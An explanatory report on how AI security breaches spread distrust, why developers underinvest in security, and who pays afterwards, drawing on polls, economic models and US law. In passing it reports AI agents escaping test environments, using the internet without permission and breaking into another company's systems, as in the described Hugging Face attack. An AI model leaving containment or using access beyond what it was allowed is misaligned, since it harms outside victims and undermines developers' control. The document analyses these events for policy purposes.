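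In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested whether people who learn of one AI system's failure expect other AI systems to fail too. Across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, they told some people that an AI system had made a mistake in a public service, such as handing out government benefits, and told others that a human official had made it. Participants then judged how likely a different AI system, or a different official, was to fail. They generalized from one AI system to another more readily than from one official to another.

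Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to how people think about groups. Most people know that officials vary, so they infer little about other officials from one bad one. They see AI systems as much more alike. According to the researchers, participants generalized more widely from an AI system's failure than from an official's, and did not simply prefer humans to machines.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports mixed results from two experiments. In the first, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant that behaved immorally. They thought worse of both the assistant and its group, and the spillover was about as large for humans as for chatbots. In the second, with 684 people, the wrongdoer had a name and was described only as an AI or a human. The spillover persisted for AIs but disappeared for humans. Naming a person seems to make people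 treat the misconduct as that person's own, but naming an AI does not have this effect.

Both studies support the idea that people generalise from one AI to others. The evidence that they do so more than with humans is a little weaker, because it appeared in only one of Manoli and colleagues' two experiments. Neither study involved a security failure. People can blame a break-in on the attacker, which might protect other AI firms' reputations, whereas an agent that escapes by itself looks more like a fault in AI in general. If the experiments are a guide, the Hugging Face attack should therefore have produced more spillover than the Drift theft. Participants also judged systems they didn't use, soon after reading short descriptions of them. Such an effect can fade within a week, or disappear when someone has work to finish and already has the tool open.

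### What customers do after an ordinary data breach

Research on ordinary breaches has studied real customers and companies, though none of the work below concerns AI products. *Data Privacy* (Martin, Borah and Palmatier, 2017) combines experiments, a study of breaches affecting 414 public companies, and a survey of customers of 15 companies in three industries. In the survey, customers who felt that a company's use of their data left them vulnerable were more likely to give it false information, criticise it to others and switch to a competitor. In the study of breaches, share prices tended to fall for both the breached company and its rivals, but a more severe breach hurt the breached company and helped its rivals.

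That pattern makes sense if customers take a small breach at one shop as a sign that any shop might have the same problem, and a very large one as a sign that this shop in particular was careless. They would then have a reason to leave for a competitor after a very large breach. For AI firms, the result would mean that the worst breaches do not necessarily cause the most spillover, but only if customers could switch to a rival they believed to be different.

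Sales records are better evidence of behaviour than surveys. *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) uses the records of a retailer that sold through several channels. It compares customers whose details had been exposed with customers whose details had not, before and after the retailer announced the breach. The exposed customers spent less and moved some of their spending to channels the breach had not affected. The most loyal customers reacted least.

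However, both groups could have heard the announcement. The comparison shows only the extra effect of having one's own data exposed, so it would miss any loss the announcement caused equally in both groups. The study therefore provides little evidence about general distrust, even within a single company.

Few customers seem to leave a company altogether after a breach. In a nationally representative survey for the research organisation RAND, only 11% of Americans who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company (Ablon and colleagues, *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, 2016). People may forget or misreport what they did, but the low figure is consistent with the behaviour of the retailer's customers, who mostly adjusted how they shopped.

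AI products could turn out differently. Someone who stops telling a chatbot private things still counts as a user in most statistics, even though the product has become less useful to them. People whose data a breach exposes may also have no account to close. Mercor's contractors could stop working for Mercor, but the clients in a Drift customer's records had no relationship with Drift to end.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

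By September 2026, the Hugging Face attack had been public for two months, and several well-known leaders of AI companies had called for slower development. Pollsters asked Americans a wide range of questions over the following weeks.

Some of these polls are more reliable than others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the AP-NORC survey reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) both try to reach a random sample of adults. AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) calls for more care because YouGov questions people who have signed up to its panel. Roser (2026) leaves polls of volunteers out of *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*,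 a comparison of five surveys, because they can be badly biased.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for *The Economist* | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
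| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Whether AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | How much trust people have in the leaders of AI companies | 74% not much or none, 24% some or a lot |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | Whether people view AI favourably or unfavourably | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |

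The gap between the last row and the others suggests that the results depend on how the question is worded. People can like AI and still think it is developing too quickly, or have no trust in the people who run AI companies. Even so, Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys.

Two polls asked about AI acting without human direction, the issue closest to the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Harm by humans would include attackers who steal tokens or hijack an assistant, but also swindlers who use a working chatbot, so the answers don't distinguish worry about breaches from worry about misuse.

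### Whether the Hugging Face attack changed opinion

Measuring the attack's effect on opinion would require a poll that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after July. The closest match is the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life. In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. By September, the share expecting more harm had fallen two points to 53%.

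That change is small enough to be due to chance. The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September poll had about as many, chance alone could shift the difference by nearly four points either way, and the adjustments pollsters make to their samples would add a little more uncertainty. The true change could be anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two. A jump of ten points that lasted until September is therefore very unlikely, at least on this question. There could easily have been a small effect, or a larger one that good news cancelled out.

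The question also covers harm in general, so someone who had expected AI to take their job since March might have given the same answer both times, even if they lost all confidence in OpenAI's security in July.

Public opinion of AI was already getting worse before the attack. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that trust among Republicans, the most trusting political group, had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year. If a poll showed a decline between spring and autumn, researchers would have to compare it with this trend before blaming the attack.

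Navigator Research's polls show the most striking change. Among Republicans, the share with a favourable view of AI exceeded the unfavourable share by 17 points in December 2025, fell one point behind it in September 2026, and was 15 points ahead again in October. Net favourability among men over 55 moved similarly, from +10 to −10 to +12. The drop could be a reaction to the summer's incidents, but it could equally reflect the warnings from AI leaders in September. The October poll came a few weeks after President Trump held a summit with technology companies, which may have reassured Republicans in particular. Some of the swing may also be chance, because results for parts of a sample vary more than the overall figure.

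An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. The two polls questioned different kinds of samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that Americans became calmer after the attack.

Two other results suggest causes other than breaches. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. More people than before thought AI was moving too fast, but worry about its effects on the environment and on schools rose more sharply. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed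 nearly level, at 45% and 44%. An event that alarmed everybody would probably have raised concern in both groups.

The evidence from Britain is no clearer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in a week of public warnings about the technology, so, judging by timing, those warnings could explain the increased worry at least as well as the attack could.

The polls therefore cannot show how the Hugging Face attack affected public trust. A better test may still be possible, because Pew Research Center (2026) asked a suitable question from 22 to 28 June, finishing 11 days before the attack began. It found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The answers had barely changed since June 2025, when 50% were more concerned, so a large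 change the next time Pew asks would stand out. However, other events in the meantime could also contribute to such a change.

### Whether people stopped using AI

Most measures of use have gone up while opinions have become more negative. Navigator Research found that 56% of Americans used AI at least weekly in October, seven points more than in December 2025. The share who never used it was roughly unchanged, at 22%, so much of the growth probably came from occasional users becoming regular ones. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found in June that more people were using chatbots and that views leaned negative, even among younger adults.

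By contrast, a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, while the share who never used it rose from 16% to 21%. Each round included about 1,300 people, so chance alone would not usually produce a six-point fall.

Hardly any respondents could have stopped using AI because of news of the attack. Roser gives the summer fieldwork as 16 June to 19 July, and the attack became public only on 16 July. OpenAI's part in it became public on 21 July, after the fieldwork had ended. The fall was steepest among people under 30, from 25% to 14%, so the end of the school and university year may have contributed.

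People may keep using AI even if they don't feel safe. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, although 63% had used it. In Navigator Research's survey, 92% of users said they used AI for personal reasons, so employers making staff use products they distrust can't be the main explanation. More likely, many people distrust AI in general but use it for tasks they consider low-risk, such as asking for a recipe, which requires much less trust than uploading a passport.

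This means that a developer may lose very few customers after a breach even when public opinion is hostile, and that usage statistics are a poor guide to whether the public thinks security is good enough.

### When losing trust is itself a harm

Distrust does damage when it leads people to choose something worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments in which participants could earn money by relying on forecasts from either a statistical program or a person. Participants who had seen the program at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it do better than the person. They gave up money because the program's mistakes put them off more than the person's did, even though the person made more of them.

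A breach could affect a hospital the same way if the hospital drops a reliable scan-sorting tool after reading about an unrelated AI firm. A breach could even weaken security. In the Navigator Research survey, 67% of people found it appealing that AI could detect cyberattacks, and 75% were concerned about criminals using AI to carry them out. A company that avoids AI altogether because of that concern can't use it to detect attacks, while attackers carry on using it.

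Distrust can also make firms less willing to report breaches. OpenAI's search of its own records brought it more bad publicity, while a developer that never searches has no findings to announce. If the public judges companies by the number of incidents in the news, the company that looks hardest for its own failures will seem the least safe. Competitors also have a reason to prefer that it stay silent, because distrust of one company spreads to the others.

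This argument has a limit, because a company that hides a breach risks having somebody else reveal both the breach and the concealment. Outside researchers found many of the agent incidents before the developers did, and Hugging Face would have announced its break-in whatever OpenAI chose to do. How firms weigh the risk of hiding a breach against the risk of disclosing it probably depends on how likely they think discovery is.

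### When distrust is the right response

People who learn that a product is less safe than they thought *should* trust it less. A firm that had become suspicious of chat agents in early 2025 and given Drift access to fewer records would have lost less data in the breach that August. This loss of trust hurts the supplier, but the supplier's poor security caused it. Restoring the trust without fixing the security would put customers back in danger.

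Generalising to other companies can also be right. In July 2026, someone who heard about OpenAI's agents might have concluded that other leading developers had the same problem. Longoni and colleagues would call that transference, which they treat as overgeneralising. Yet the conclusion was correct, since Meta, Anthropic and Google all found similar behaviour once they looked. There would have been much less reason to suspect a simple invoice-sorting program with no internet access.

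The right amount of spillover depends on how alike the firms are. Imagine that one AI developer in five has poor controls, and that a developer with poor controls has a 50% chance of a public containment failure in a given year, compared with 5% for a developer with good ones. When a failure at company A becomes public, the chance that A has poor controls rises from 20% to about 71%. What to think of company B depends on what the two share:

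| How B's controls relate to A's | Chance that B has poor controls |
|---|---|
| B chose its controls independently | 20% |
| There is an even chance that B uses the same ones | 46% |
| B certainly uses the same ones | 71% |

The numbers are invented, but their range shows that a customer who drops B after A's failure may be making a mistake or acting sensibly. Outsiders seldom know enough about either company's controls to tell which. Companies that build on the same model or library share weaknesses, so a customer who distrusts all of them after one fails may understand the risk better than one who assumes that different brands use different software.

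Better evidence would show whether distrust follows real differences in security. Researchers could tell all participants about a breach at company A, then split them into three groups. One group would see an independent audit in which company B passed the test that A had failed, another would see an audit in which B failed it too, and the third would see no audit. If trust in B recovered among people who saw it pass, their earlier distrust was a reasonable response to missing information. If their trust stayed low, they were probably reacting to AI as a category. The group that saw B fail is needed because people who trust B more after any audit, whatever the result, are not responding to security either.

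Surveys could do something similar over time by naming individual developers. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the heads of major AI companies as a single group, so the answers can't show whether people distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Asking the same people about each company every few months would show this, particularly if pollsters compared the answers with the companies' records of incidents and repairs. Those records would have to include failures found by outsiders, or a company could make its record look better by not looking for failures.

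If hospitals that drop an AI tool after a breach elsewhere then miss more urgent scans than hospitals that keep it, distrust is harming patients. But if the hospitals that keep the tool later have breaches of their own, the others had good reason to drop it. Researchers can make that comparison only if hospitals record when and why they stopped using a tool, and what happened to their patients afterwards.

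## Why a developer's own security budget leaves out other people's losses

A developer has less reason to pay for preventing a breach if the breach would drive away few customers. Even a company that adds up its own costs and benefits correctly will spend too little on security when part of the damage falls on people who can't recover their losses from it. The Council of Economic Advisers calls this "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count weak cybersecurity among the external costs of AI and observe that AI's harms generally fall on people other than those who cause them.

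### How a firm sets its budget

Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) set out what has become the standard way to work out a security budget. A firm's expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by what the breach would cost the firm. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, so a firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

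Suppose an AI developer has a 20% chance of a serious breach this year. Spending d million dollars on extra security lowers that chance to 0.2/(1+d), one of the formulas Gordon and Loeb use. A breach would cost the developer $20 million and cost outsiders another $160 million, for which nobody would compensate them. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Extra security | Chance of a breach | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost | Outsiders' expected loss | Total for everyone |
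|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.0 | **3.0** | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 | **11.0** |
| 6 | 2.9% | 0.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 11.1 |

The developer spends $1 million on security and stops there because a second million would save it only about $670,000, even though it would also save outsiders $5.3 million. Counting everyone's losses, the best budget is $5 million, which cuts the total expected cost from $19 million to $11 million. But that budget would leave the developer $2.7 million worse off, and all of the gain would go to other people.

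A short formula gives the same answers. If L is the loss counted in the budget, and all amounts are in millions of dollars, the best spending is √(0.2 × L) − 1. This comes to $1 million when L is $20 million (√4 − 1) and $5 million when L is $180 million (√36 − 1). A loss nine times as large justifies a budget five times as large, because each additional dollar spent on security prevents less loss than the one before.

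A firm can account for outsiders' losses without spending the full amount of those losses on security. For the two families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it did nothing. In 2015, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, they extended the model to include outsiders' losses. The 37% ceiling then applies to the combined expected losses of the firm and outsiders. In the example, this raises the ceiling from about $1.5 million to about $13.2 million, and the best budget of $5 million is well below the new ceiling.

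Real firms can't apply such a neat formula, because, as Gordon and Loeb concede, there is no simple way to find out how likely an attack is or how often one would succeed. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so their model is a poor guide to protecting something like the weights of a very dangerous AI system. Outside losses are even harder to estimate, since the victims may never tell the developer what happened to them. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate how large outside losses are and how much of them the law shifts back to the firm.

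### Flaws that a firm has no reason to fix

The firm's best security budget is sometimes zero. Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas describes systems that become extremely expensive to protect when they are very vulnerable. In one of their examples, with a possible loss of $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if an attack would otherwise succeed between about 10% and 70% of the time. Below that range there is little risk left to remove, and above it any sum the firm could sensibly spend would barely reduce the risk.

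Counting outsiders' losses greatly widens the range of systems worth spending on. If the total loss were $4 million instead of $400,000, the same formula would justify some spending on any system whose chance of falling to an attack was between about 0.5% and 97%. A firm that counts only its own $400,000 loss would therefore spend nothing on a system with an 80% chance of falling to an attack, even though the firm and outsiders together would gain from protecting it.

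Some flaws in AI models may well be of this kind, since repairing them can require expensive retraining. Musser and colleagues expected some owners to keep systems online despite known flaws. An owner who does this could be applying Gordon and Loeb's rule correctly if most of the damage would fall on somebody else.

### When other firms' neglect makes care less worthwhile

A firm's safety can also depend on how careful other firms are. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with airlines that transfer luggage to each other. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still load a bomb that a partner airline failed to find.

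Their numerical example has two airlines. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a 10% chance that a bag it checked in itself causes a disaster costing 1,000. If its partner doesn't screen, there is also a 20% chance that the partner passes it a bomb. Screening costs 95, and a second bomb adds nothing to the damage. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

| | Partner screens | Partner doesn't screen |
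|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | 95 | 295 |
| **Airline doesn't screen** | 100 | 280 |

Screening saves the airline 5 if its partner also screens, but leaves it 15 worse off if the partner doesn't. Without the partner's screening, the airline's benefit drops from 100 to 80 because some of the disasters it would have prevented still happen, through the partner's luggage. The two airlines can therefore settle into both screening, where each expects to lose 95, or neither screening, where each expects to lose 280. In the latter case, an airline can't gain by starting to screen on its own.

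Computer networks are more exposed than airlines, because a bomb destroys one plane while an intruder on one machine may reach all the others. With the same percentages, if nobody else protects their machines, the benefit of protecting one is 80 in a network of two, about 13 in a network of ten, and less than 2 in a network of twenty. The comparable benefit for one of ten airlines would be about 82. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that in a large enough network, no firm has reason to pay for protection unless it expects others to do so.

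The Drift theft partly fits this model, because a customer's own strong passwords did nothing to stop it. But in the model, a firm can do nothing about danger from others, while Drift's customers could have given the chat agent access to fewer records. The assumption is closer to the truth for companies that had LiteLLM on their computers only because another program had installed it.

One company's investment in security can also give others a reason to invest. When screening costs between 80 and 100, for example, an airline has a reason to screen once its partner does. A few large companies might therefore get the rest of an industry to improve by refusing to connect to poorly protected suppliers. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could do the same by making security a condition of membership.

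### Choi's model of how much AI to deploy

A company can reduce its risk by spending more on defence or by using AI for fewer tasks. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models both decisions together. The firm in the model deploys AI rather than developing it, but a developer that gives its own agents wide access faces the same choice.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for financial services |
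|---|---|---|
| α | How widely the firm deploys AI | The firm chooses it |
| d | What it spends on defence | The firm chooses it |
| θ | How capable the AI is | 2 |
| μ | How ready the firm is to make good use of AI | 2 |
| λ | How severe a breach is for the firm | 1.25 |
| e | Outside loss for each dollar the firm loses | 1.0 |

Deployment (α) is an index, not a percentage. It brings the firm benefits of (θ + μ)α, but reorganising work around AI costs α²/2. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), so it rises with deployment and falls with defence (d). A breach does λαθ of damage to the firm. This damage rises with the AI's capability (θ) because Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI access to more data and more authority to act. Outsiders lose e times as much as the firm, so the total damage is (1 + e)λαθ.

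If there were no risk of a breach, the firm would deploy 4. With the risk, its best choice is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), which for financial services is 5 − 2√2.5, or 1.84.

For a planner who counts everyone's losses and controls both deployment and defence, a breach is twice as bad as it is for the firm, so λ becomes 2.5. The best deployment is then 5 − 2√5, or about 0.53. The planner also spends about 1.24 on defending each unit of deployment, more than twice the firm's 0.58.

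A regulator who can limit deployment but can't make the firm spend more on defence has to be stricter than the planner. At the firm's usual level of defence, each unit of deployment causes outsiders an expected loss of 1.58. Subtracting that from 1.84 gives the deployment the regulator would allow, 0.26. This is half of what the planner would permit, because the firm spends too little on defence.

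The example also shows that a profitable decision can do more harm than good. At a deployment of 1.84, the firm earns a profit of about 1.69, while outsiders lose about 2.91. The model leaves out any benefits AI may bring to anyone other than the firm, which could change that comparison.

Everything that separates the planner and the regulator from the firm comes from e, and Choi assumed its value instead of measuring it. The value for λ has a better basis, since Choi scaled it to IBM's figures for the average cost of a breach, which were $6.08 million in financial services and $4.88 million across all industries. For e, Choi uses 0.3 in retail, 0.5 in industry, 1.0 in financial services and 1.5 in health care. Small changes in it have large effects:

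| Outside loss per dollar of the firm's own (e) | Planner's deployment | Regulator's deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on e, the right policy for the same firm could be to leave it alone or to stop it from using AI at all. The model therefore can't determine how much AI a bank should use, and Choi presents the numbers only as illustrations. The model is more reliable in showing that when outsiders bear some of the damage, the planner never wants more deployment than the firm does, and generally wants less.

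A more capable AI can widen the gap between how widely the firm and the planner want to deploy it. If the AI's capability rises from 2 to 2.2, the firm's best deployment rises from 1.84 to 1.88, while the planner's falls from 0.53 to 0.51. The firm considers the upgrade worth the extra risk, but the planner also counts the greater damage to outsiders.

That result depends on the assumption that more capable AI gets more access. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, but concedes that no dataset shows whether access grows with capability. If a firm gives each system only the access its task requires, a better model no longer does more damage, and the planner has no reason to cut back after an upgrade.

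### What companies tell their investors

No company publishes a security budget that separates its own losses from other people's, but company filings give indirect evidence of which harms a firm treats as its own problem. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to an outsider belongs in the filing only if it could cost the company money.

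Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used AI models, checked against a human coder, to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after the event, they checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk by its next regular filing.

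Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of the 796 system failures, in which AI systems broke down, made errors or came under attack. They did so for 2% of the 169 cases of harm to social systems, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In one undisclosed case, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets lost readers and revenue, but Google's owner, Alphabet, did not mention that kind of risk in its filings before and after the change.

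The gap also appears within individual companies, so it can't be explained only by some companies writing more thorough filings than others. Alphabet had disclosed the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. At Microsoft the figures were 60% and none, and at Meta 61% and 4%.

We would expect this if companies attend to harms that cost them money. But the 2% figure is weak evidence about breaches, because an attack on an AI system counts as a system failure, the group that companies disclose most often. Their descriptions of who was harmed are better evidence. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents where an AI system failed or proved unsafe, or 64%, the passages about the risk named only the company itself as harmed.

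The study can't show that companies neglect the harms they leave out of their filings, because Allmendinger and colleagues looked at disclosures, not costs or security budgets. Filings exist to inform investors, so omitting a harm to the public may be lawful, and a company could spend heavily to prevent a harm it never mentions there. The study also had to exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not file with the SEC, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

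Disclosure has also improved. Companies failed to disclose the type of risk for 61% of system failures from 2016 to 2019, but for only 19% from 2024 to 2026. They may be taking these failures more seriously, or warnings about AI may have become routine.

### Whether reputation does the job

Many people would object that a developer already pays for harm to outsiders, because a bad breach drives away customers and investors. This objection is stronger than it may look. In the budget example, suppose a breach also costs the developer $25 million in lost business, on top of the original $20 million. The developer would then spend $2 million on security instead of $1 million, and the total cost to everyone would fall from $19 million to $14 million. That $5 million saving is most of the $8 million that the ideal budget would save, even though the lost business is less than a sixth of outsiders'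 losses. With $60 million in lost business, the developer would spend $3 million and the total saving would be $7 million.

So if the first few security measures prevent most of the harm, a developer's expected loss of reputation only has to be large enough to justify paying for those measures, even if outsiders would lose much more. Where a weakness needs one large and expensive repair, a moderate loss of reputation might not be enough to justify it.

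Few customers seem to leave a company after a breach, so the company often loses little business. Business customers can be less forgiving. Mercor, for example, lost Meta as a customer after its breach.

The risk of a falling share price may also push developers to spend more on security. Researchers measure this effect with event studies, which compare how a company's shares moved when the news came out with how they would normally have moved that day. Martin, Borah and Palmatier found that breaches tended to lower share prices. A 1% drop costs the shareholders of a $500 billion company $5 billion, far more than the whole loss in the budget example.

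The same 1% costs the shareholders of a $500 million company only $5 million. Outsiders' losses don't shrink in proportion, because a small supplier's product can be very widely used. The poisoned LiteLLM library came from a small company and put firms worth many times as much at risk.

A fall in a company's share price after a breach is investors' estimate of the company's losses, including lost sales, fines and settlements, so it isn't an additional penalty. Investors have no financial reason to sell over harm to people who buy nothing from the company and can't make it pay through the courts, however severe that harm is.

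There is little evidence on how share prices respond to AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tianqi Jiang and others, who found that prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk behind it. Investors may have already taken the risk into account, and so disciplined the company before the incident. Or a general warning may be enough to reassure them. The wording of company filings gives some support to the second explanation. Allmendinger and colleagues found 845 incidents where the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after. In 45% of these, the company left the passage unchanged, and in another 44% its changes added nothing about that risk.

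Business customers can also reward security by paying more for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one AI developer sells to several competing firms. The model's errors cost those firms money, so the developer can charge more for a safer model. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the developer may invest too little because it has to share the gains with its customers.

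For instance, a safety improvement might cost the developer $3 million and be worth $1 million to each of five customers. If the developer can capture only half of that value through higher fees, it would earn $2.5 million, so it won't make the improvement, even though the customers would gain $5 million in value. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. It includes harm to bystanders only to the extent that the harm costs the firms money, for example through fines or a damaged reputation. Bystanders have no part in the bargaining.

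Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong company. Kunreuther and Heal point to Pan Am, which did not survive the 1988 bombing of its Flight 103, although the bomb was in a bag that another airline had checked in. Similarly, if intruders get into a clinic through its AI supplier and leak patient records, patients will probably blame the clinic and may never learn which supplier was involved. The supplier then keeps its public reputation and loses business only if the clinic finds out and switches to another supplier.

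Public pressure sometimes makes companies act, as in several cases that Allmendinger and colleagues describe. The self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, so it is hard to tell how much companies would have done to protect their reputations without the threat of a penalty.

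## Who pays after a breach: victims, courts, regulators and insurers

Victims of a breach bear their own losses unless somebody acts to shift them. A fall in the developer's share price does not compensate the victims. Hugging Face paid its own staff and outside specialists after OpenAI's agents broke in, and its users replaced their access tokens on their own time.

Victims usually have to bring a legal claim to recover a loss from the developer, and the claim has to be worth more than it costs. Suppose an employee who costs the company $75 an hour spends 40 hours working out what a warning about stray AI agents means for it. The company has lost $3,000, and a lawyer could easily charge more than that before filing anything. A class action solves this problem only if many victims have claims similar enough for one court to decide together.

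After a cyberattack, plaintiffs typically sue the company that was breached, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, which cites the lawsuits against Equifax and Change Healthcare. That company is often a victim too, and it can try to recover the money from its supplier. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compares this with a shop that sells a homeowner a faulty product, gets sued, and then pursues the manufacturer.

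The second step often fails. SolarWinds escaped liability for the 2020 attack that spread through its software, according to Surnow, but it paid $26 million to settle with shareholders who had lost money on its stock.

### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is the most likely basis for a private claim against an AI developer in the United States. The victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

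The victim must also show that the harm was foreseeable, which becomes easier with every similar incident. OpenAI would now find it hard to argue that nobody expected agents to leave a test environment and attack an outsider. Its staff saw an agent using the internet without permission in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

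Reasonable care is harder to define, because developers have few settled practices for containing agents. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push developers towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

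Victims may be able to show fault without knowing what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court might reason similarly about an agent that turns up inside another company's network. The inference is weaker when spies steal a model's weights, since a determined government might succeed even against a careful developer.

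Several companies may share the blame. Meta said its model got onto the internet because Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests for Meta, had set up a test wrongly, according to the Independent Tribune. The company that the model hacked would have to decide whether to sue Meta, Irregular or both. If it sued both, they could dispute how much each owed.

### Losses that are purely financial

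American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court considered a gas leak near Los Angeles that drove thousands of households from their homes for months. Local businesses lost customers but suffered no injury or property damage, and the court ruled that they could not recover their lost income. It saw no sensible way to limit who could sue once it allowed claims from people whose income depended on the neighbourhood.

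A breach that spreads between companies raises the same difficulty. The Mercor contractors who could not log hours while Meta paused its projects are in much the same position as those businesses. Courts make exceptions when the defendant and the victim had a special relationship, for example because the defendant was doing work meant to benefit the victim. A supplier's direct customer might qualify, but a bystander rarely will.

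Laws against hacking give a hacked company a way around this limit. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act lets a computer's owner sue for losses, including the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. Such checks probably made up a large part of Hugging Face's costs. The act allows three years to sue, so Hugging Face has until at least July 2029.

But the act covers only someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes someone else to. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intent, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI program carries out the intrusion, according to law firms cited by the Independent Tribune. In August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim against Perplexity under the federal act. Perplexity's agents had entered private customer accounts on Amazon's site,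 but they were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that escape from a test.

### The defence that California has abolished

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", which a developer might otherwise raise against all these claims. The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the relevant text.

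If a company's agent wipes another firm's records, the section prevents the company from defending itself by saying that the agent chose to do it. The company can still argue that its own conduct didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that the other firm shares the blame because it had left its system open. The section doesn't create strict liability, and a plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim.

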